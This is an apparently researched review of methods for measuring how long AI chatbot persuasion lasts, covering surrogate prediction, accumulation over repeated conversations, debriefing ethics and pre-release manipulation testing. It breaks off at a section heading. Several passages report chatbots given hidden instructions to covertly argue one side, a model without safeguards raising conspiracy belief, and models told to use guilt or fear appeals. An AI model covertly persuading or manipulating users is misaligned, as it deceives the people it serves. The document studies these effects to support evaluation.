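Developers can run a similar test by leaving out one type of persuasion at a time. For example, they could build the index from data on models that used facts and stories, use it to predict the delayed effect of models that used flattery, and compare the prediction with the effect measured at follow-up. If the index predicts poorly for the type left out, there is little reason to trust it for other new types of persuasion.

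Athey and colleagues also show how far off the prediction can be when surrogacy fails. Suppose the type of conversation could change late belief by at most c pp among people with the same early answers and starting characteristics. If the other assumptions hold, the true delayed effect is within c pp of the prediction. With a prediction of 3.2 pp and c = 3, the true effect could be between 0.2 and 6.2 pp. Developers can't estimate c from the data, so for an unfamiliar kind of persuasion a cautious developer has to choose a large value and accept a wide range.

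### Which early measurements to use

Belief after one week is the strongest candidate for predicting the later effect. By then, most of the influence of politeness and fresh recall should have faded, and the question is the same one asked later. Predicting from one week to six months also skips the steepest part of the curve, where the three formulas above disagree most. The immediate rating alone is a much weaker predictor, because conversations with similar immediate effects have had very different effects a month or two later.

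Recall is also worth measuring, since in studies of corrections and inoculation, people who remembered more kept more of the effect. But it can mislead when people keep a conclusion and forget the arguments for it. The recall question also has to make sense in both the treatment and control groups. A control participant who talked about cats can't answer "What did the chatbot say about rent control?", so it is better to ask everyone to list reasons for and against rent control.

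Confidence may matter because a firmly held new opinion could be harder to dislodge. But a person can also be very sure that the chatbot is wrong, so researchers need to combine the confidence score with the side the person is on before including it in a simple weighted sum. No follow-up study of AI conversations has yet tested whether early confidence predicts how long a change lasts.

Participants' starting characteristics can also help predict a later effect. Hill and colleagues describe an experiment by Chong and Druckman in which strong arguments about urban growth changed opinions, but most of the change had faded after 21 days. The change lasted in the small group who scored highest on a test of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. An index that ignored this trait could mispredict the later effect if a new study recruited many more such people than the old one.

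### Simulated participants

Researchers could use large language models to answer surveys in the role of participants, which takes seconds and avoids having to pay people and trace them months later. Most of the evidence so far on how well this works concerns immediate answers, and that evidence is mixed.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) repeated, with LLMs in place of the participants, an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of political headlines with or without AI feedback on the headlines' credibility. The simulated answers could show whether an effect existed and in which direction, but not reliably how large it was or how much it varied between groups. A retained share is a ratio of two effect sizes, so errors in estimating either one affect it directly.

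In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), every model failed to reproduce participants' initial positions in a simulated social media debate. When the models started from their own versions of those positions, their belief changes differed significantly from people's. The differences were no longer significant when the researchers supplied realistic starting positions, although some models did better than others. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the models' belief changes matched people's. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tests models on real arguments whose effect human readers had confirmed, but it too looks at a single round of persuasion.

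Simulated delayed answers are also a problem. A language model prompted to answer as if a month has passed can only predict what a person would say after a month of forgetting, talking to friends and reading the news. It has very little data on AI persuasion after a month to learn from. Using simulated follow-ups as the old data for a surrogate index would be circular, because the link between early and late belief would itself be the model's prediction. Researchers can still use simulated participants to find confusing questions or rehearse the analysis before they recruit anyone.

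## Measuring influence that builds up over many conversations

The delayed effect of one conversation doesn't show what happens to someone who uses a chatbot every day, because they may hear an argument again before its first effect has faded. The next chat might remind them of points they had begun to forget, add new ones or present the other side. It might also do very little because they have already heard the arguments.

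### A formula for accumulation

The simplest assumption is that every conversation adds the same effect, a, and that a fixed share, r, of whatever has built up survives until the next conversation. The effect right after the nth conversation is then:

- a × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = a × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

With more conversations, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the effect settles into a steady state, in which each conversation adds exactly as much as people lose before the next one:

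- right after a conversation = a ÷ (1 − r)
- just before the next one = r × a ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose people have one conversation a month and each conversation adds 12 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study found that about 39% of the effect remained after one month, so we can set r to 0.39.

| Monthly conversation | Right after it | Just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 pp | 4.7 pp |
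| 2nd | 16.7 pp | 6.5 pp |
| 3rd | 18.5 pp | 7.2 pp |
| Steady state | 19.7 pp | 7.7 pp |

Nearly all of the build-up happens in the first three months. If the conversations alternated between the two sides, people's beliefs would instead swing back and forth, eventually reaching 12 ÷ 1.39 = 8.6 pp towards whichever side they had heard last.

The formula soon stops working when conversations are more frequent. If an effect decays exponentially to 39% after one month, about 80% of the effect remains after a week, so weekly conversations would add up to a steady state of about 60 pp. People who start at 50 on a 100-point scale can't move that far. A fixed r also assumes exponential decay. If effects follow a power law instead, old ones fade so slowly that the total never levels off. With weekly conversations, the total reaches 47 pp after eight conversations and passes 100 pp within a year.

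In reality, *a* should shrink as people get tired of the subject or have less room left to change their beliefs. It could also grow for a while if they come to trust the chatbot. *r* probably won't stay fixed either, since a second conversation can refresh the memory of the first and make its effect last longer.

Researchers can test whether effects simply add up by randomly assigning people to four groups, which have a persuasive conversation in the first month, in the second month, in both or in neither. Control conversations fill the gaps. After the second month's conversation, they calculate:

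- departure from adding up = both − first only − second only + neither

With the numbers above, the formula predicts effects of 16.7, 4.7 and 12 pp for the three persuaded groups, so the departure is zero. A positive departure would mean that the conversations reinforce each other, and a negative one would mean that the second conversation adds less for people who have had the first. Because the test combines four averages instead of two, detecting a departure of a given size takes twice as many people per group as detecting an ordinary effect of that size, and four times as many in total.

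### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied repeated persuasion in something close to everyday use for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, file uploads and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For four weeks participants got used to the chatbot by planning trips, checking political claims and doing similar tasks. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks:

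- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It was to do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally.
- 1,106 people used the chatbot without this instruction.
- 632 people also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

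Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. They answered one question about basic income in each of seven weekly surveys and three in the final survey. In each group, 81% of participants completed the final survey.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (95% interval 0.31 to 0.41). In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023. None was statistically significant, and they showed no clear upward trend.

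The chatbot rarely had a chance to discuss basic income, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it. Velez and colleagues then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the platform for all groups, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the study. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

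### The effect of being assigned and the effect of being exposed

The 0.034 is an intention-to-treat estimate, meaning it compares the groups as randomly assigned, including the 40% of the covert group who never encountered the subject. This is the right figure for predicting the effect across all users if a company secretly changed its chatbot's instructions in this way.

It doesn't show how much the argument moved the people who heard it. Comparing them with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who often talk to a chatbot about jobs and money may hold different views on basic income anyway. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the effect of assignment by the increase in exposure that assignment caused:

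- effect among those exposed = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 = about 0.067

Velez and colleagues report 0.068, calculated from unrounded numbers. The 0.51 means that, among respondents to the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Statisticians call the 0.068 a complier average causal effect, where compliers are people who hear the argument if assigned to it and not otherwise.

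The calculation assumes that assigning people to hear the argument didn't prevent anyone from hearing it. That is safe here, because only about 1% of the other two groups heard it. The calculation also assumes that assignment affects opinion only through conversations that argued the assigned side, which is less certain because some conversations mentioned basic income without clearly taking that side. If those mentions also moved people in the intended direction, 0.068 is too high.

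Even 0.068 is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. Exposure was also slight, since the covert group averaged only 1.2 persuasive conversations per person, or about 2.7 among those who had any. The experiment therefore shows how little persuasion a discreet chatbot delivers, but it is a weak test of whether persuasion accumulates over many conversations.

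Velez and colleagues checked whether more exposure produced a larger effect. To predict how often the chatbot would find an opening with each person, they replayed that person's earlier conversations under the covert instruction. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 in the lowest third, but were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence against accumulation, because if every conversation had the same effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third, a difference too small for this study to detect.

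Some evidence also suggests that the effect fades quickly. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of exposure was 0.14. Among those who had one in the seven days before, it was 0.087, close to the 0.068 for everyone. But the researchers did this analysis after seeing the data, and people with a recent opening may differ from the rest in other ways.

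### Why one open conversation did more

Velez and colleagues say the effect was small mainly because the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income and a passing mention has little influence. The chatbot raised the policy in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. When it did, the sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The platform's two models were persuasive enough in a separate experiment, where a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

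A company could tell its chatbot to push harder, but users might notice. Even with this restrained instruction, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and was less willing to keep using it. The researchers conclude that experiments with a single persuasive conversation probably overstate the risk to democracy, and that evaluations should also measure how often persuasive content reaches users.

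They name limits that could make the study overstate or understate the effect of covert persuasion in other settings. Many people have no firm view on basic income, and the payments and added features created more opportunities to persuade than ordinary use would, so covert persuasion may be even weaker elsewhere. But a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions, and its users would have used the chatbot for longer than four weeks. Participants also knew that they might encounter persuasive information.

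Timing also complicates the comparison between 0.034 and 0.36. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, but they measured the covert effect at the end of eight weeks, when some of the persuasion was weeks old and had had time to fade. If 39% of the open conversation's effect had remained a month later, as in the UK policy study, it would have been 0.14, or about four times the covert effect instead of ten. The covert effect would probably have shrunk by then too, but nobody knows by how much.

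Velez and colleagues preregistered a second final survey four weeks after the first, but they canceled it because the covert effect was so small. That is understandable for the covert group, which had hardly any effect left to track. But it also means the study has no delayed measurement of the open conversation, whose effect was large enough to follow.

An earlier test on the same platform did measure effects after a delay. During the habituation period, the researchers paid all 4,423 people enrolled at the time to discuss social media's effects on mental health with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that defended social media's effects or one that gave a balanced account. The chatbot that took a side moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101, about 60% of that. Later surveys repeated the same five questions.

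| Weeks since the first measurement | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

By the ninth week the effect was no longer statistically significant. An exponential curve through the first two estimates predicts an effect of 0.04 at nine weeks, and a power law predicts 0.08. The last estimate is too imprecise to rule out either. The researchers didn't preregister this test, and somewhat different people answered each survey, so the 60% retention figure is only approximate. Still, the study shows that a chatbot people use for other things can shift their opinions for several weeks if they discuss the subject with it at length.

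### Other studies of repeated use

Daily conversations can change what people believe about AI itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions acted warmly and sought a relationship with the user, while others were cold and formal. At the end, people who had talked to the warmer versions rated AI 4.93 points more likely to be really conscious on a 100-point scale.

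In a parallel study, 1,506 people had one session with the same models and answered the same questions about a month later. The difference was only 0.88 points and not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about AI in general takes repeated conversations.

That may be right, but the timing of the measurements again differs, this time in favor of repeated use. People in the four-week study answered on the day of their last conversation, while the others had not talked to the model for a month. A single conversation might have had a similar effect that faded before anyone measured it. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, although they recruited both samples from the same pool.

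A fairer design would randomly assign people to one conversation or many, schedule the single conversation for the same day as the last of the many, and measure both groups minutes afterward and again a month later. In the monthly example, the accumulation formula would give an initial effect of 12 pp for one conversation and 19.7 pp for many, falling to 4.7 and 7.7 pp a month later, so the ratio between the groups would stay the same. If the ratio grew instead, repetition would have made the change longer-lasting as well as larger.

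Kirk and colleagues' data also give reason to doubt that every conversation has the same effect. People rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The researchers also ran weekly tasks in which the AI tried to influence moral judgments and charitable giving, and they plan to report those results separately.

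In a shorter study, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured changes day by day. They asked people to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, or one with no personal information. The analysis covers 992 people who completed all five days. About 10% of those who finished the first session dropped out before the fifth.

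Over the five days, participants in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and became more inclined to take its advice. They also became more accepting of other people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Personalization had no detectable effect on closeness, and both personalized groups ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than the group without personalization.

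Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes shared by all groups to repeated exposure. But every group talked to a chatbot every day, so the study can't show how answers would have changed without the conversations. Answering the same questions five days in a row could itself have changed the answers. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons between types of chatbot. The study ended on the fifth day, so it also can't show whether any of the changes lasted.

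*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period but measures belief less directly. It describes a public dataset of 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults, who each had one conversation a week for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four language models, and each person discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation every time. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how strong their initial arguments still were and how much the conversation had changed their views. They also said how they would divide €100 between themselves and a charity.

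Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analyze these answers in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* and find that people stayed largely anchored to their first ratings, with a typical change of about 10 points from one week to the next. But people's answers to "how much did this change your views?" can stay stable while their views keep changing. Someone who answers 30 every week may have moved a little further each time, or may be reporting the same small change four times.

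The dataset also has no group that talked about an unrelated topic, and the models had no fixed side to argue for, so researchers can't use it to measure how much the conversations changed anyone's beliefs. It includes only the 29% of 2,644 registrants who completed everything and passed the quality checks. For studying accumulation, its most useful part may be the statements of at least 50 words that participants wrote about their current view after every conversation. Other researchers could rate whether each statement is for or against a position and follow each person across the four weeks.

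### What weekly questions add and what they risk

If researchers measure belief only at the start and end of a two-month study, they can't distinguish an effect that grew steadily from one that appeared in the first week and then stayed level. They also can't tell whether a late jump came from the chatbot or from something in the news that affected the groups differently. Weekly questions can show when belief changed, and they provide some data on people who drop out halfway.

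A rating taken just before a conversation measures only the effect that has lasted from earlier ones, while a rating taken right after it also includes the new conversation's effect. In a steady state, dividing the effect before a conversation by the effect after it gives r, the fraction that lasts until the next conversation. In the monthly example, that is 7.7 ÷ 19.7, or 39%. The daily ratings in the personalization study and the weekly ratings in *Talk2AI* were taken after the conversation, so they can't be used to separate the new effect from the lasting one.

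Asking every week increases the risk of retest effects, since people may want to keep their answers consistent, which could hide a gradual shift. The questions may also prompt people, including those in the control group, to think or read about the subject. In a study of covert persuasion, they can expose the attempt, since people who answer a question about basic income every week are more likely to suspect a chatbot that keeps bringing it up. Velez and colleagues reduced this risk by asking about other policies too.

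Researchers could also give each person only one of the seven weekly surveys, chosen at random. But each weekly estimate would then use only a seventh of the sample, and its standard error would be about 2.6 times as large. In the basic income study, the standard error would rise from about 0.02 to 0.05, which is larger than the covert effect.

A better compromise is to question a random quarter of each group every week and everyone else only at the start and end. The weekly standard errors then double to about 0.04, so researchers can track a large effect from week to week but not one as small as 0.034. They can also compare the weekly quarter's final estimate with that of the other three-quarters, which weekly questions can't have influenced.

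## Debriefing participants without ending the measurement

Ethics rules require researchers who mislead participants to debrief them afterward, which means telling them they were misled and correcting what they were told. If researchers debrief participants right after the conversation, a follow-up a month later measures the combined effect of the persuasion and the correction. If they wait until the follow-up to debrief, they can measure how much of the persuasion remains, but some participants spend that month believing something false because of the study.

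The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows some delay in debriefing. As Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* quotes it, psychologists must explain a deception as early as is feasible, preferably when someone's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. Data collection includes the follow-up. A US federal exemption for low-risk experiments is harder to use. According to Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, it covers only studies unlikely to have "a significant adverse lasting impact." Researchers who plan a follow-up because they suspect that false beliefs will last would have difficulty showing that their study qualifies.

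### How well debriefing works

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard reported two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. They gave participants false scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then debriefed them by explaining that the scores were random. Participants' impressions of their own ability still partly followed the scores, an effect psychologists call belief perseverance. One possible reason is that participants had already found their own explanations for doing well or badly, and those explanations survived the correction. When the researchers also described perseverance to them, the false impressions generally disappeared.

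Newer experiments suggest that a debriefing has to name the specific falsehood. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed 439 students a video of a theft and used leading questions to mislead some of them about what the thief took and the color of a woman's jacket. They randomly assigned everyone to no debriefing, a standard one, or a detailed one that named the error about the stolen item but not the one about the jacket. They tested everyone again about eight days later. The table covers people who had at first accepted the false detail.

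| Still gave the false answer | No debriefing | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen item | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Jacket color | 77% | 78% | 74% |

Political claims may be harder to correct than details few people care about, such as the color of a stranger's jacket. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of COVID-19 misinformation and found that the misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who had a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in a group that saw no misinformation. The estimated 5.9-point reduction is imprecise, so the debriefing could have removed none of the effect or nearly all of it.

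Clayton and colleagues then tested a debriefing with a full fact-check and a box people had to tick to confirm they had seen false information. In two experiments it made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard version had no discernible effect. But people who have just ticked that box may feel obliged to give answers that match it, and the researchers say a longer study should check whether the change is sincere and lasting. *Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs*, an experiment with 896 Americans, also found that only a debriefing with fact-checks reduced belief in false news, and that the standard one slightly reduced belief in true news.

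Researchers rarely check whether their debriefings work. Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues reviewed 346 papers for *Best Practices for Ethical Conduct of Misinformation Research* (2022) and found that 27% reported a debriefing and only one reported measuring its effect. That paper, *Fool me twice* (2020), compared 630 people who had seen fabricated political stories six months earlier with 474 new recruits and found no lasting harm. But after six months, the stories might have had no effect even without a debriefing.

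*Debriefing works* used a one-week delay instead. The researchers were unwilling to leave anyone uncorrected during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they showed each person two of four fake stories, chosen at random, and debunked them immediately. A week later, they asked about all four. The 1,547 participants rated the debunked stories 18.9 out of 100 for truthfulness and the new ones 22.1, so seeing and then debunking a story evidently didn't increase belief in it. This was an easy test, however, because for three of the four stories, fewer than 10% of people had initially believed the story.

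### Correcting a belief that an AI has just created

The effect of a persuasive conversation on belief is harder to undo than the effect of a headline. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory.

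These participants then read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. Next they talked to a standard GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut every false claim in it. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, where standard GPT-4o also did the persuading, belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 15.4 and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior went from 49 to 99 and then to 10.

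Costello and colleagues took the last rating right after the correction and report no later one, so their study doesn't show whether the reversal lasted. They also had no group that heard the case for a theory without being corrected afterward. The last rating is especially open to demand effects because participants had just confirmed that the AI had probably misled them.

A rough calculation shows when people would end up believing the theory more than they did at the start. Suppose a share p of the persuasion and a share c of the correction remain after a month, and the two effects simply add up:

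- net change = 13.6 × p − 19.2 × c

Belief ends above its starting point if c, the share of the correction that lasts, is less than 0.71 × p, where p is the share of the persuasion that lasts. If 40% of the persuasion lasted, as in the UK policy study, c would have to be less than 28%.

The correction may well last, since it resembles the 2024 debunking conversations, whose effect had hardly faded after two months. But people in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study forgot many corrections within a month, and a warning that comes after the arguments is one of the conditions for a sleeper effect. Researchers could find out whether the correction lasts by recontacting corrected participants and comparing them with people who had a control conversation. This follow-up is the easiest to justify because nobody has to stay misled.

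### Giving the chatbot something safer to argue

Researchers can also reduce the need for a correction by restricting the chatbot to true claims. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue using only accurate information. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. This protects people from most invented evidence but not from a misleading selection of facts, so a debriefing still has to supply the missing context. Without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's pro-conspiracy conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points.

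A study that uses only true claims can't show how long people keep believing claims an AI made up. It also needs more participants, because detecting an effect of 4.6 points instead of 11.9 takes almost seven times as many.

Researchers can also use a low-stakes or invented topic, which Greene and colleagues recommend wherever the research question allows it. If a chatbot falsely claims that a fictional mayor took bribes, nobody will vote differently or skip a vaccine because of it. But participants also won't have existing loyalties, see the claim in the news or argue about it with friends, any of which could affect how long a real belief lasts. Such a study may also make debriefing look too effective. Clayton and colleagues found that standard debriefings worked more consistently on nonpolitical myths, such as toilets flushing in opposite directions in each hemisphere, than on political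 misinformation.

Using policy issues on which reasonable people disagree is a compromise. People have real opinions about rent control, and if the chatbot sticks to accurate claims, researchers only have to disclose that it was arguing one side. Randomly varying the side keeps the study from pushing all its participants in one direction. But since changes in policy opinions seem to fade quickly, a developer who tested only those could conclude that persuasion is short-lived when false factual beliefs would have lasted for months.

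Researchers could instead study how long people stay persuaded of something true, but the results may not apply to false beliefs. In the first of the 2026 experiments, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. The news and other people are also more likely to support a true belief later on, so false beliefs could fade faster.

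### Delaying the correction

To measure how long a harmful false belief lasts, researchers have to leave at least some participants uncorrected for a while. Asking participants to consent to incomplete disclosure can make this more acceptable. Brown University advises researchers to tell people before they join that parts of the study will not be explained until it ends. The 2026 consent form included a warning that information in the study might not be accurate.

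This respects people's right to decide, but it doesn't protect them from acting on a false claim or repeating it to others before the correction arrives. Brandeis University's *Deception in Research* says that deception is generally not allowed if people would have refused to take part had they known everything, which excludes many of the most harmful topics. A warning may also make participants more skeptical than ordinary users, so the study could underestimate how long an AI's influence lasts outside it.

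Researchers can limit the number of people they leave misled by debriefing a random part of the sample at once. Greenspan and Loftus did this for a week with their harmless details, then debriefed everyone. Suppose a chatbot argues for a false claim to 1,000 people while another 1,000 have a control conversation. The researchers correct 750 of the first group immediately and the other 250 after a month. If everyone returns and ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the comparisons with the control group have these margins of error:

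| Treated people in the comparison | What it measures | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, if nobody has a correction | Lasting persuasion | 1.8 pp |
| 250 without a correction | Lasting persuasion | 2.8 pp |
| 750 with a correction | Whether the correction lasted | 1.9 pp |

The researchers leave only a quarter as many people misled, but the margin of error grows by less than 60% because they can still use the whole control group. If 40% of a 13.6-point effect remained, they would easily detect those 5.4 points.

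Each of the 250 still faces the same risk as before, and the group is too small to tell us much about extreme reactions. If 7% of them moved by 40 points or more, that would be about 18 people, too few to learn how long large changes last. People who learn they were deceived may also be less willing to come back. In *Unringing the bell*, a study of false memories, 101 of 123 debriefed participants answered a follow-up three days later, and the researchers suspect that those who felt aggrieved were less likely to respond.

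A stopping rule adds protection against unexpected harm. Fresno State's *The Ethical Principles* reproduces an older version of the psychologists' code, under which researchers who delay a debriefing have a special responsibility to monitor the study. Researchers could decide in advance to correct everyone immediately if the immediate effect exceeds 15 percentage points, if participants report acting on the claim, or if events make it more dangerous, such as a measles outbreak during a study about vaccines.

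If researchers corrected participants' beliefs early whenever a chatbot's immediate effect exceeded a set limit, they would lose the follow-up for the most persuasive chatbots. Developers would then have long-term results only for the weaker ones and could underestimate how much influence lasts. Researchers can keep some information by asking for a final belief rating just before the correction, unless even that delay is unsafe.

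Researchers could also correct individual participants, for example anyone whose belief rises above 90. Leaving these people out of the analysis would make the delayed effect look too small, because they are the most persuaded. It is better to keep them in the sample, treat what they would later have believed without the correction as unknown, and calculate bounds on the effect, as for people who drop out.

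### People who never see the correction

If researchers wait until the follow-up to give the correction, people who drop out may never get it. Researchers can email it to them, but many won't read it. McCambridge, Kypri and Wilson (2012), in *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?*, tested how many people read an emailed explanation, using 11,943 New Zealand students they had misled about the purpose of a study on drinking. They randomly assigned the students to receive the explanation in the email itself or through a link. Only 24% of those who got a link opened it, and half of these kept the page open for 36 seconds or less.

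Suppose a chatbot makes a false claim to 1,000 people, and 700 return for the follow-up, where they get the correction. If 24% of the other 300 open an emailed link to the correction, 228 people remain uncorrected, almost a quarter of the original group. The true number could be higher, since people who ignore a survey invitation may ignore the next email too.

Putting the correction in the email itself, starting with the subject line, is therefore safer, although McCambridge and colleagues could not tell how many students read theirs. Researchers also need a way to reach people, and in *Debriefing works* only 2,282 of 4,228 participants gave a valid email address. Greene and colleagues suggest sending everyone a link through the recruitment platform, with their consent, and adding a button that takes people who quit early straight to the debriefing. In a delayed design, the button could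 instead take anyone who leaves the study for good to a correction.

Participants may open the correction without taking it in, so a short quiz is useful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) required one. Greene and colleagues also recommend letting people withdraw their data once they know about the deception. This could bias the results if angry participants do so more often, but withdrawals seem to be rare. In the two experiments by Greenspan and Loftus, 14 of the 837 people who completed both sessions withdrew their data.

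### Keeping names and transcripts

To link participants' answers across waves, researchers must keep an identifier for each person. An account number from the recruitment platform is safer than a name or email address, but the platform can still connect it to a person. The conversation may also identify someone who mentions a workplace or an illness. In a study of conspiracy theories, it also records political beliefs that the person might not want an employer to see.

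The correction in the 2026 experiments was specific because the second chatbot had the transcript of the first conversation. If the correction is delayed by a month, researchers have to keep each transcript linked to its participant until then. They could instead list the false claims right after the conversation, store only that list with the participant's number, and keep the transcript separately under a random code.

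The consent form should tell people how long researchers will keep their contact details, whether they may get in touch again, and who will see the conversation. Costello and colleagues put all the conversations from their first experiment on a public website, which lets others check how the AI persuaded people. Researchers who plan to publish transcripts need permission and should first remove personal details as well as names, because a distinctive story can still identify the person who told it.

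After the last wave and the debriefing, researchers can delete the file that connects participants to their answers. McCambridge and colleagues told students in their final email that they would now delete the list of addresses. Once these records are gone, nobody can add another follow-up, so researchers who might want one after a year have to ask for permission at the start of the study.

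## Fitting delayed measures into testing before release

Google DeepMind has tested more than 10,000 people to see whether one of its models can manipulate users, but it measured every effect within a single session. To measure lasting effects, a developer has to fit a follow-up of weeks or months into a release schedule that may leave only days for it.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The 10,101 participants rated a topic, learned more about it and rated it again. In the finance studies, they split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third of participants read cards that favored one side. The others had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told one version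 of the model not to deceive anyone and the other to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear.

Participants could then act on their final answer. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and could give up some of their bonus to support a campaign group, invest in their chosen fund or try a food supplement. The session ended with a debriefing.

The model's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health, where the version told not to deceive strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The version told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies on public policy, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but was often no more effective. Results also varied by country, with India differing from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from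 one topic and country holds elsewhere, and this probably applies to how long an effect lasts too.

Akbulut and colleagues list several limitations, including the artificial setting and the restriction to text, but they don't discuss whether the changes last. Adding a later survey to their design wouldn't be enough to measure this, because the debriefing would already have undone some of the persuasion. The cards also argue for one side, so a later difference between the groups would depend on how much of each effect remained, the cards' and the model's. If the cards' effect faded faster, the model's lead could grow while its own effect shrank. The policy studies would be the easiest to extend, because people are unlikely to keep a preference between two fictional supplements for a month.

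### What developers and regulators ask for

Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over its interactions with people, and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

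The definition doesn't say how long a change has to last, but duration matters for estimating the harm. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for models at this threshold, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly. If it does, much of the harm depends on beliefs that last for weeks or months.

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses later versions only if they are meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the reasons for considering the model safe. To detect such gains, it looks at features such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and sometimes runs lighter versions of its risk tests. A version retrained to be warmer might score the same on general benchmarks even if its influence on people lasted longer.

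Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on manipulation that includes independent external testing, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities it assesses. Akbulut and colleagues cite documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that refer to manipulation or related ideas, but say that standards for testing for manipulation are still at an early stage.

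They write that in the EU, both the AI Act and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A delayed measure of belief would be useful evidence under such a rule whenever people would not act on the belief until weeks later.

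### Releases come faster than follow-ups

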